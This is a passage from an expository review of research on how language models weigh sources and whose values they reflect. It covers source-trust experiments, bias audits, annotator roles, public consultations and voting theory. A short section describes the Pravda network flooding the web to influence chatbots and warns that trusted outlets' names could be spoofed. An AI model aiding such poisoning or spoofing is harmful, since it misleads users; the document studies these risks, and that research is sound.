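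The largest gains came on tests where the model rated or chose between answers written by others. On one test of honesty, it scored 72.1, compared with 54.1 under ordinary DPO. When the model had to write its own replies, its score rose only from 31.1 to 34.2 on Arena-Hard and from 39.3 to 39.9 on a test of following instructions. A model may thus get much better at recognizing the honest reply to a patient without becoming much more likely to write it.

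## Which sources and whose views released models favour

Developers rarely publish full details of how they weighted their sources, so researchers also test finished models. Most of these tests put a source's name in the prompt and measure how much the name changes the answer.

### Trust in a prompt and trust in training

Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ answers a question $q$ after reading that source $s$ supports claim $c$. Trust in a prompt means that the probability of an answer $a$,

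$$P_\theta(a \mid q,\ s \text{ supports } c),$$

depends on $s$ while the parameters stay the same. Trust in training means that

$$P_{\theta_s}(a \mid q)$$

depends on $s$, where $\theta_s$ are the parameters after training on a document from that source. The document is no longer there when the model answers.

The model that Mayne and colleagues tested mostly rejected false claims when documents containing them, with warnings, were in its prompt, but it believed the claims after training on the same documents. A model that dismisses a thread from an abusive forum in its prompt may therefore still have absorbed a great deal from that forum in training.

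Prompt tests give indirect evidence about training, because training produced the preferences a model shows. If a model consistently favours one newspaper over another, it must have learned something that distinguishes them. These preferences also matter because models now search the web for users and choose which pages to rely on.

### Preferences between named sources

Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) tested twelve models' preferences among news outlets, research journals and conferences, and online shops. They asked some questions directly, such as which of two outlets had higher journalistic standards. They also showed each model two texts with the same meaning, attributed them to different sources and asked it to pick the better one. A model that judged only the content would have no reason to favour either. Each source's score was the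 share of its comparisons that it won.

Larger models had stronger preferences, and the models with strong preferences ranked the sources similarly. The preferences a model stated when asked directly often didn't match its choices. GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when it chose between stories.

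The preferences also depended on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. A sensible reader would treat a medical journal the same way, and a single weight for each source could not produce this pattern. The effect was weaker for news outlets, which cover many subjects.

Other preferences are harder to justify. Models reacted differently to an outlet's age and the year it was founded, although both give the same information. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the outlet was identified by name, but only 53% of the time when it was identified by its handle on X. The model apparently didn't connect the handle with the organization. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by imitating the name of a trusted source.

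### How much weight a source gets

A model can prefer good sources to bad ones and still believe the bad ones far too much. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how far a source moves a model's answer. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a certain news site gave a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was the true value or a third, half, double or triple of it. The 132 sites varied separately in popularity and in reliability, which the researchers took from a composite of existing ratings.

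Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the change in a model's answer was almost unrelated to the site's reliability, with rank correlations from 0.02 to 0.06. These figures combine questions with very large and very small answers, so a large change may only reflect a large answer. Comparing pairs of sites that gave the same figure for the same question removes this problem. In those pairs, the more reliable site moved the model further 51% to 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The size of the change correlated slightly more with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03).

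The models partly misjudged the sites and only partly used their own judgements. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models to rate each site before answering again, the models' ratings correlated with the external ratings at 0.41. The changes in the models' answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, but with the external ratings at only 0.09.

Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true figures, but no better at favouring reliable sites. The researchers suggest that a model can often judge a claim by reasoning from what it already knows, but must know about a source to judge it. The newest model they tested, GPT-5, is more than a year old.

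### One source or two

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) used whole documents instead of a single attributed figure. GPT-4o wrote texts about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to 4chan and fan fiction. The researchers labelled each text with a web address and instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often three models failed when the untrustworthy source was 4chan.

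| Task | Failure | GPT-4o (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | o3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question with only 4chan to go on | Answers instead of admitting ignorance | 99.5 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Answer when 4chan contradicts *Britannica* | Doesn't give *Britannica*'s answer | 10.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Write a summary from both | Includes the fact from 4chan | 19.7 | 6.7 | 40.7 |

When sources contradicted each other, OpenAI's o3 nearly always followed *Britannica*, but it also nearly always repeated 4chan when it had no alternative source. All the models could identify the better sources when asked. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but still included in its summary a grant programme that only the fan fiction mentioned.

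These results suggest that models are much better at choosing between two sources than at deciding how far to believe one. Khan and colleagues found strong preferences when they showed two sources side by side, while Ashkinaze and colleagues found almost none when they showed one at a time. The comparison is imperfect, because Ashkinaze and colleagues used only news sites, and the documents from *Britannica* and 4chan also differed in style. Ahdritz and Kleiman found higher error rates on real news articles, which resemble each other more.

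If the same holds in training, it would help explain why labels have so little effect there. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that models often don't see several documents together during training, let alone several on the same subject. The model then sees a page of the forum without a page of the handbook that contradicts it.

### Hints from a source that is always wrong

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues tested whether models discount a source when the prompt describes it as unreliable. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions and added a sentence such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)". The researchers chose the suggested option regardless of whether it was correct. They ran each question hundreds of times with and without the hint to measure how much the hint changed that option's probability.

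A simple rule described the results well:

$$\text{log-odds with the hint} \approx \text{log-odds without it} + \alpha_s + \eta.$$

Here $\alpha_s$ depends only on the source, and $\eta$ depends only on the question and the suggested option. For Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B, the average increase was 3.86 when the hint came from a professor and 2.40 when it came from a dog. An increase of 2.40 raises an option from 50% to about 92%. The model trusted the professor more, but the dog's hints still had more than 60% of the professor's effect.

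In another test, Guo and colleagues stated how accurate the source was. Suppose a predictor names the correct option with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If the named option is correct, the predictor names it with probability $r$. If a different option is correct, the predictor names this one with probability $(1-r)/3$. Bayes' rule therefore adds

$$\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

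to the option's log-odds. A predictor that is right 25% of the time is only guessing and should change nothing. A predictor that is never right rules the option out. The table compares this standard with how often Qwen and Google's Gemma 4 E2B chose the named option.

| Stated accuracy | Change in log-odds under Bayes' rule | Gemma chooses the option (%) | Qwen chooses the option (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
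| No hint | – | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| 0% | $-\infty$ | 73.2 | 79.1 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 70.8 | 83.5 |
| 25% | 0 | 71.8 | 84.6 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 75.3 | 93.6 |
| 100% | $+\infty$ | 77.7 | 96.0 |

Both models moved towards an option that the prompt had in effect ruled out. Stated accuracy made some difference to Qwen and very little to Gemma. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds by about 0.44 in both models. When the researchers put the professor's hint in a mock web page and warned that the page was untrusted, the hint's effect on Qwen fell from 3.67 to 1.71.

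A hint that the answer is *not* a certain option did move both models away from that option. This matches the fine-tuning experiments, in which denying a claim within the sentence kept models from believing it, but adding a warning about the sentence did not. In both settings, models seem to respond much more to the claim itself than to comments about its source.

The study used models with only about 2 to 4 billion parameters, because running each question hundreds of times on a large model would cost too much. Larger models may handle stated accuracy better. The study also can't show whether the models misunderstood the percentages or understood them and followed the hint anyway.

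### Whether a track record carries over to another subject

A model that trusts a source on one subject, such as anatomy, may also trust it on another. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested for this transfer. She told six models about two forecasters in a fictional village who had predicted the river's level each week for 20 weeks. One had been right 18 times and the other 10 times, no better than a coin toss. Each forecaster then endorsed explanations of other events. For example, a forecaster might blame a recurring fever on conditions in the goat pens or on spirits of the burial ground.

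Models rated how likely each explanation was on a scale from 0 to 100. Five of the six rated a natural cause 18 to 30 points higher when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the other forecaster did. When the cause was a spirit, the difference was at most 6 points. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B relied on the record for new river forecasts but hardly at all for anything else.

Guan tested whether the models ignored the record only because spirits seemed too implausible for any endorsement to matter, by asking them to answer as residents of a village where everyone assumes that spirits exist. Their ratings of the spiritual explanations then started at 26 to 63 points, which left plenty of room to rise. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the better record still added only 5 to 9 points to spiritual explanations, compared with about 25 for natural ones. DeepSeek-V3 showed a smaller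 gap in the same direction. For Qwen3.5-27B the gap disappeared, so implausibility probably explains that model's original result.

The models also responded to how a forecaster explained their method. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, every model gave the forecaster's record less weight on questions about natural causes, even though the forecasts were just as accurate. In the village of believers, the same explanation led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to extend the record to questions about spirits, where it was now worth 21 points. The model seems to have treated the record as evidence about whatever had produced the forecasts.

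This is mildly encouraging for differential trust, since most of these models didn't treat success on one subject as a reason to trust a source on every other. In one exception, from a further test, the river record moved DeepSeek-V3's ratings of real religious claims, about God and the afterlife, by 31.5 points. The experiment also didn't cover values, because whether a spirit caused a fever is a factual question, even if nobody can check the answer. Adding a moral claim to the same design, such as that the village should tell the sick how ill they are, would show whether models also trust a good forecaster more about what people ought to do.

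### Whose views the answers resemble

A model's trust in particular sources can look like a political opinion. Khan and colleagues used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that presents one article each from the left, centre and right on every event. They asked models to choose one article per event, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the names noticeably changed which articles they chose. Models chose right-wing articles more often when these appeared under the name of a centrist or left-leaning outlet. Auditors who only counted the chosen articles would have mistaken much of this trust in names for agreement with the content. Instructing the models not to be biased had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

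Researchers also compare models' answers with survey data. Guan used a survey in which people rated their confidence in one of their religious or scientific beliefs, then imagined that a trusted expert had called the mechanism behind it a mystery. She gave models each person's background and attitudes and asked them to answer as that person. The models' initial ratings were close to the human averages. But people's confidence in religious beliefs fell by 0.61 on a seven-point scale, while the models' average changes ranged from a fall of 0.25 to a rise of 0.09. So a model can match a group's stated views without reacting to new information as the group does.

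When the models answered as themselves, they rated the religious beliefs between 2.1 and 3.4 and the scientific ones between 5.5 and 6.1. The people had rated their religious beliefs at 5.4, but they already held those beliefs, so the gap isn't a fair measure of how far the models differ from the public.

Guan also found that models assign credibility differently from people. In an earlier survey across 24 countries, people found obscure New Age statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader, whereas the models mostly favoured the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements as equally meaningless ones in the vocabulary of physics, most of the models switched to the scientist. They apparently trusted a speaker whose words fitted the role. By that standard, a forum user who has learned to write like a doctor would seem credible on medicine.

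Reward models also favour some values over others, which can affect any language model trained on their scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared ten openly available reward models. Those built on Llama tended to favour words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, such as care for others. The difference remained when the researchers trained both in the same way on the same preference data. A reward model's values therefore come partly from its base model, not only from annotators' judgements.

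*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023), the best-known early audit, compared models' answers to US opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. Some models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal and well-educated people, and models represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Developers have long since replaced those models. The method also doesn't show why a model's answers resemble a group's. The group may be right, or its members may have written much of the training text or rated the model's answers during training.

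### Whose writing passes the quality filter

Quality filters act earlier, by selecting the pages a model is trained on. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which scored pages by their resemblance to sources such as Wikipedia and books. They applied it to articles from US high school newspapers and found that those from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. The filter's scores didn't track the factual accuracy of news sources or the literary acclaim of books.

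*AboutMe* (2024) extended this kind of audit to ten filters, using web pages where people describe themselves. Some quality filters behaved as if they were selecting by topic, and filters meant to keep English text could miss English from some parts of the world.

The bias works as a fixed weighting of sources, though nobody chose it on purpose. If nurses in poor rural areas write about caring for patients in a style that the filter scores badly, their views count for less before any annotator or reward model is involved. These audits show whose text a filter removes, but not how much the removal changes a model's values. Measuring that would require training two models, one with the filter and one without, and giving both the same tests.

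### Attempts to flood the web

Outsiders can also try to change the balance of a company's sources by publishing large amounts of text online. The most widely discussed case is Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites. In 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network published more than 3 million articles a year. The sites were hard to use and had few human readers, so the organization suggested that they might be aimed at search engines and language models.

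Evidence on whether this worked is mixed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Later that year, an audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found that chatbots repeated such claims in about 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in about 8%. The researchers thought the chatbots mostly did so when reliable sources had written little on the subject.

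The results probably differ partly because the two groups asked about different claims and worded their questions differently. Neither audit shows that the articles influenced training, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and can repeat a page they have just found. To test for influence in training, researchers would have to turn search off and compare a model trained before the articles appeared with one trained afterwards.

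Flooding relies on repetition, but a false source can also use a trusted source's name. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which studied how models that process images and text judge eight news outlets, warns that someone could use a source's identity to make content look more credible or to suppress it. The paper also compares the models' judgements with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets. Those ratings are contested, so agreement with them shows only that a model follows one professional standard.

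### Where the preferences come from

Tests of finished models can show that a model has a preference, but not which training choice produced it. Khan and colleagues looked for a cause by counting how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten public collections of training text. The counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News had high counts and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. However, the counts didn't separate praise from criticism, and the researchers didn't test how often each outlet appeared overall or what the documents said about it.

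Models from different companies rank sources similarly, which could come from the web text they share or from the similar ways companies tune them. Khan and colleagues found that two models with the same Llama base but different later training had markedly different preferences, which suggests that tuning matters. Guan sees the same two possible explanations for her results. Models may accept mystery in religion because religious writers do, or because companies train their assistants to treat faith with respect.

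Reward training could also explain why models follow useless hints. Guo and colleagues trained a small artificial model with one informative source and one useless one. At first the model hardly responded to the useless source. After they rewarded it equally for following either source, it began to follow both, though it still followed the informative one more. This shows that rewarding agreement can create misplaced trust, but the researchers couldn't establish whether it did so in Qwen or Gemma because they had no access to those models' training records.

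Guan suggests comparing an open model before and after its tuning, which would separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training. Tracing a preference to particular documents would take more work. To find out why a model favours the BBC, for example, researchers could train one copy on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the pages that discuss the BBC's reputation, then repeat the comparisons between identical stories.

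## Whose values should get more weight: arguments, public consultations and rules

Tests of released models can show whose views a model favours, but not whose views it should favour. That depends partly on what developers want from annotators, the people whose judgements they collect. Coyne distinguishes three roles annotators can play: extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, supplying evidence, and exercising authority as representatives of the population.

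### What each role requires

Annotators who extend the designers' judgement should answer as the designers would. Developers should therefore recruit people who tend to agree with them, ask which reply best fits company policy, and check the answers against a key they wrote themselves. They can overrule or drop annotators who depart from the key. Majority voting works well enough because all the annotators are trying to match the designers' judgement. OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, followed this pattern. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

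Annotators who supply evidence can give developers a reason to change their minds. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as the right dose of a drug, developers should choose people who know the subject and can usually go with the majority. If it concerns what a community finds offensive, they need a representative sample or people who know the community well. They should then keep the percentage who gave each answer, including the outliers, because they are trying to measure the spread of opinion.

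A single crowd worker has no authority over how a system should behave. Coyne thinks a group can acquire that authority if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developers consent to follow its decisions, which makes the group a kind of "mini-legislature". The developers can't check those decisions by comparing them with their own answer key or by measuring how much the members agree. How to combine the members' votes is a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual default, and Coyne notes that losers have more reason to accept it when they vote on many issues and can expect to win some. The two dissenters in the earlier example lost on all 20 disputed replies, so they would have little reason to accept majority rule.

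Some of these roles conflict. A group can't represent the public independently if the developers remove members who disagree with them. Evidence and authority are more compatible. For example, people accept a jury's verdict both because juries often get the facts right and because the court chose the jurors at random. Instructions that don't specify a role also cause confusion. An annotator who must judge whether a reply is "harmless" may apply company policy, personal conviction or local custom, and developers then train on a mixture of all three. Coyne is most worried about companies that describe their annotators as independent experts or representatives while keeping control of the outcome. Such a company appears to share responsibility for any harm but still has most of that responsibility.

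### One disputed reply under each role

Suppose a patient is dying, and her son asks a hospital's AI system to leave the diagnosis out of its messages to her. The system could tell her anyway, ask her how much she wants to know, or do as her son asks. The company behind the system, which has a policy of full disclosure, collects the following answers.

| Role | Who answers | Question | Answers | What the model learns |
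|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | 10 contractors trained on company policy | Which reply fits our policy? | 9 tell her, 1 ask her | Tell her |
| Evidence about facts | 20 doctors and nurses who care for dying patients | Which reply leaves patients least distressed and misinformed? | 15 ask her, 5 tell her | Ask her |
| Evidence about a community | 1,000 people who match the population | Which reply do you find most acceptable? | 45% family's wish, 35% ask her, 20% tell her | Opinion is split |
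| Authority | 100 people chosen at random | Which reply should the system give? | 55 family's wish, 45 ask her | Follow the family's wish |

Fifteen of the doctors and nurses, a majority, disagree with company policy. If their job were to extend the designers' judgement, they would fail the company's test and lose their places. Treated instead as witnesses to what happens to patients, they give the company a reason to change the policy.

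The survey and the panel draw on the same population and lean the same way, but only the panel's decision is binding. The company has promised to follow it even if it thinks the panel is wrong. After the survey, the company knows how opinion divides but can still choose any of the three replies. It could therefore defend any of three incompatible rules, each supported by a sound procedure.

### Different roles for different questions

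Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each. The designers can decide whether a model sounds excited or neutral, because nobody else has a strong claim to a say in their product's style. People with medical knowledge should judge doses. A community survey can establish whether quoting an offensive word from a song would offend people. For political controversies, Coyne favours a representative body with authority. The hospital could likewise ask doctors whether a prognosis is accurate, and ask a panel about who should control what the patient hears.

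This costs more than a single process, and each further division of the questions brings less benefit than the last. Developers also have to combine the results. If the doctors' reward model gives a higher score to asking the patient and the panel's gives a higher score to asking the family, someone must decide how much each model counts. Coyne replies that every existing system contains such a weighting, even if nobody chose it, and that developers can again ask whether designers, experts or representatives should settle conflicts between values. Asking this makes the choice visible, though someone must still decide on the weights.

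People will also disagree about which role fits a question. Someone who believes in objective moral facts may think evidence can settle the hospital case, while someone who doesn't may think it is only a choice for representatives to make. Coyne would rule out the evidence role when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. But persistent disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no standard, since scientists have disagreed for decades about questions that had answers.

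It can be hard to decide who should choose how a model handles even plain facts. One of Coyne's examples is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer but assigns the choice to representatives, because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A critic could object that the panel could then vote to withhold a fact from users.

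### Letting developers choose

A company has a reputation to protect and perhaps an interest in free speech, so it has some claim to decide how its model talks. Coyne adds that when designers decide, everyone knows who is responsible for the harm a model does. If hundreds of annotators share the decision, perhaps nobody is. A small team can also write a coherent document and explain its reasons, which separate votes are unlikely to produce. Anthropic took this approach with *Claude's new constitution* (2026), publishing a long text it had written and explaining the thinking behind it. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, partly so that outsiders can criticize it and help improve it.

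An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that a handful of employees make these decisions through opaque internal processes. Other people can complain about published rules but have no power to change them. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), an article in the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*, profiles the ethicists who shape Claude's values. The quotation in its title points to another difficulty, because if morality isn't objective, ethicists can't claim to know moral facts that other people have missed. Developers who only want a model to reflect their own judgement don't need that claim, but they do need some other reason why millions of people should live with the result.

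One reason they could give is that dissatisfied customers can choose another company's model. Being able to switch helps someone picking a writing assistant, but it does little for the dying patient, whose hospital chose the system, or for anyone if the competing models share the same leanings.

### Giving experts more weight

People who have been through a situation often notice harms that outsiders miss. This can be a reason to give their judgments about values more weight, just as doctors' judgments get more weight on the dose of a drug. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that social position affects what people are able to know, to argue that evidence about harm should come from a wide range of annotators rather than a proportional sample. If people with a rare disease make up 1% of the population, a proportional panel of 100 would include about one of them, even though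 they may know the most about how a careless reply hurts.

Choosing experts on values already requires a judgement about values, which is a familiar difficulty. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) add that choosing experts in advance prevents a process from recognizing expertise that nobody expected. They instead let participants judge which values are wiser. In their trial, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although the researchers had given those women no extra weight.

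This is an attractive way to avoid naming experts beforehand, but it relies on other participants recognizing experience. If most of them have never met anyone with the disease, they may not see why a patient's way of judging replies is wiser than their own.

### Counting everyone equally

Widely used models affect everyone, and almost none of those people agreed to the values in them. Coyne warns that leaving the choice of values to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism, and thinks decisions with a large impact are more legitimate when a representative body makes them.

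*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes such a body for the United States. A representative group of 100 citizens would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions from texts submitted by AI companies, research organizations and any member of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Companies could decline to follow any of the three, but their models would then not qualify for federal contracts. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues for a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity. That assembly would decide how fast AI should advance, not what values it should have.

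Giving everyone's views equal weight assumes that people have views to count. Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores that the same annotator gave to very similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs in one dataset and 36% in another. They also examined 44 cases in which someone had scored exactly the same exchange very differently. They judged that 57% of these came from people with no real opinion on the matter and 32% from people who formed a view on the spot. Teams in OpenAI's grant programme on democratic input also found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day.

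Supporters can reply that snap judgements are a poor guide to what people would think after learning about a subject, which is why Frazier's council would prepare for three months. But experts in government and industry would write the briefing materials, so the people whose influence the council is meant to balance would help shape what it knows. Also hearing from critics of the companies would reduce this problem. A council of Americans would also represent only a fraction of the people who use the models.

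### A different model for each group or user

If people disagree about values, developers could let them use models with different values. A religious hospital and a secular one, for example, could each use a model that reflects its own standards, without having to agree on one set. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that a single set of behaviours will probably never suit everyone, and raises the possibility of several defaults that reflect different value systems.

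This works best when a model's answer affects only the person who asked for it. In the hospital case, a model tailored to the son's values would follow his instruction to keep the diagnosis from his mother, although she bears the consequences. Klingefjord and colleagues give a political example in which every campaign has a model that faithfully helps it win votes. Competition may then produce ever more persuasive propaganda, which most people would regret even though each model did what its user wanted.

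Defenders of personal models can accept limits that apply to everyone and allow variation within them. People may agree more easily on a short list of limits than on a complete set of values. They would then disagree about who should decide what goes on the list. In the hospital case, whoever decides would have to settle whether a relative can ever speak for a patient.

### Why no voting rule settles the matter

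When developers merge disagreeing annotators' answers into one training signal, they choose a voting rule, even if they don't think of it that way. Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, that developers should use social choice theory to choose it. In that field, economists and mathematicians have studied for decades how voting rules treat minorities, whether voters can gain by lying, and whether adding a near copy of an option changes the winner. Developers who invent their own procedures may repeat mistakes that this research could have prevented.

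The theory can't supply a perfect rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and produce one group ranking. He set three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

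Arrow proved that no rule meets all three for every possible set of rankings. Majority voting on pairs of options illustrates the problem. Suppose a third of a panel prefers telling the patient, then asking her, then following the family's wish. Another third prefers asking, then following the family's wish, then telling. The rest prefer following the family's wish, then telling, then asking. Two thirds prefer telling to asking, two thirds prefer asking to following the family's wish, and two thirds prefer following the family's wish to telling. Whichever reply the developers choose, two thirds of the panel prefer another.

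Averaging the positions in people's rankings always gives an order, though sometimes with ties, but it breaks the second condition. Suppose three people rank telling first, asking second and the family's wish third, while two people rank asking first, the family's wish second and telling third. The average positions are

$$\text{telling: } \frac{3(1)+2(3)}{5}=1.8, \qquad \text{asking: } \frac{3(2)+2(1)}{5}=1.6,$$

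so asking wins. Now remove the family's wish, which nobody ranked first. Telling averages $(3+4)/5=1.4$ and asking still averages 1.6, so telling wins, although nobody has changed their mind about those two replies. Whoever chooses which answers to show annotators can therefore influence which answer wins.

Arrow's conditions concern only rankings. More rules become possible if people also report how strongly they feel, but developers then need the same kind of common scale that they need when training for the worst-off group. Klingefjord and colleagues object to voting and averaging because these methods ignore the circumstances in which a value applies and favour the middle of current opinion over what people come to see as they learn. They prefer a shared structure that many people build and approve, as on Wikipedia, and think its extra information may help with some of social choice theory's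 difficulties. But the structure can't guarantee a consistent order, because judgements about which values are wiser can also form a cycle, with A judged wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A.

### Writing a constitution with the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. The organizers sought a sample that matched US adults in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The organizers looked for statements with support across groups that otherwise disagreed.

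The resulting paper, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), describes the clearest case of a consultation that changed a model. The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with another trained on a developer's principles. The paper reports that the first model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer.

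The experiment shows that developers can train on public principles without an obvious loss of ability, but not that the public's values are better. The two texts may also have differed in wording and length. Klingefjord and colleagues think many of the statements were too vague to guide a model. For example, participants agreed that an AI should always do the right thing, but a model can't work out from that what to say to the dying patient. Participants also agreed that an AI should not give advice, which would rule out much of what people use a chatbot for.

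### Asking which values are wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to get answers that were more than slogans by asking people about choices they had made. They gave a representative sample of 500 Americans three deliberately divisive prompts, including one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what they would focus on in such a situation. It then wrote a "values card" listing what mattered to the participant in itself, not just as a means to an end.

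A participant who began with "pro-choice" might end up with a card about helping the girl make her own decision without pressure. One who began with religious authority might end up with a card about helping her find people in her life with more experience. A model could follow both cards in one reply, which it couldn't do with the slogans.

Participants then compared cards and judged which value was wiser in a given situation. Value B counts as wiser than value A if someone who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A, perhaps because B includes what was important about A or balances it with something else. The researchers collected these judgements in a "moral graph", in which each link records a situation, a value and the value judged wiser.

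Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if others hadn't voted their own value the wisest. This is strong support for a process on such divisive subjects. But participants can be satisfied with a process that reaches poor conclusions, and the chatbot that interviewed them may have nudged them towards values that a language model would rate as reasonable. The researchers did not train a model on the graph, so its effect on a model's behaviour is unknown.

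### Public comment on OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's consultation covered more countries. In 2025 the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and roughly a third living in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

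People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure only roughly measures support for the Model Spec, because participants never read the Spec. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its ranking model interpreted the Spec.

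Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. According to LLMBase, a site that summarizes AI news, OpenAI adopted a change on political content for broad audiences but not proposals on political content tailored to individuals or on erotica. Participants had not considered some of OpenAI's concerns, such as whether a permissive rule could allow large-scale manipulation. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

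In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public preferences but had no authority, because OpenAI kept the final decision. The company acknowledges that it set some proposals aside. The consultation changed a document that guides training, but OpenAI did not report testing how those changes affected a model's behaviour.

### Asking people for their reasons

The same participants had also written and rated criteria for good replies. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released these as a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. Two of its criteria had positive average ratings but would be hard to satisfy in the same reply. One was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and the other was to include Islamic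 context that explains why people there accept the practice.

The researchers offer two ways of handling this. The full version keeps all the usable criteria, including those that conflict. If participants gave a criterion an average rating of $\bar r$, on a scale from −10 to 10, and $n$ people rated it, its weight is

$$\bar r\, n^{1/4}.$$

A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average gets a weight of 10, and so does one that a single participant wrote and rated 10. This protects unusual views, but it also rewards anyone who writes their own criterion and gives it the top score. The shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. For the question about Senegal, it kept neither of the two conflicting criteria. The researchers acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

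To test the criteria, they had 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals ranked the higher-scoring reply above the other in a little over 60% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The researchers also averaged each reply's position to get a ranking for the whole group, and the scores matched the order of about three in four pairs. Written reasons therefore predict the group's average ranking better than they predict one person's choice. The average ranking could depend on which replies the researchers included. They present the scores as a way to see how far existing models differ from what the participants wanted.

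Larger surveys have asked broader questions. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans published by Anthropic (2026), 64% feared that AI would cause job losses and 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work. These answers may help a company choose what to build, but they give little guidance on what a model should say when two people's values conflict.

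### Laws that select or reveal sources

Governments have begun to influence the same choices by law. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to train on data from lawful sources. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 requires companies to sample each source before collecting from it, and to leave it out if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. This includes content that endangers state power or damages the country's image.

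This rule gives a whole source zero weight because of part of its content. Suppose 6% of the posts on a medical forum accuse officials of hiding an epidemic, and a company's assessors count these posts as harmful. The rule would also exclude the forum's other posts, including its advice to patients. It favours sources that stay within the government's limits on political speech. It also aims to exclude violent and discriminatory material, which is a more widely shared goal.

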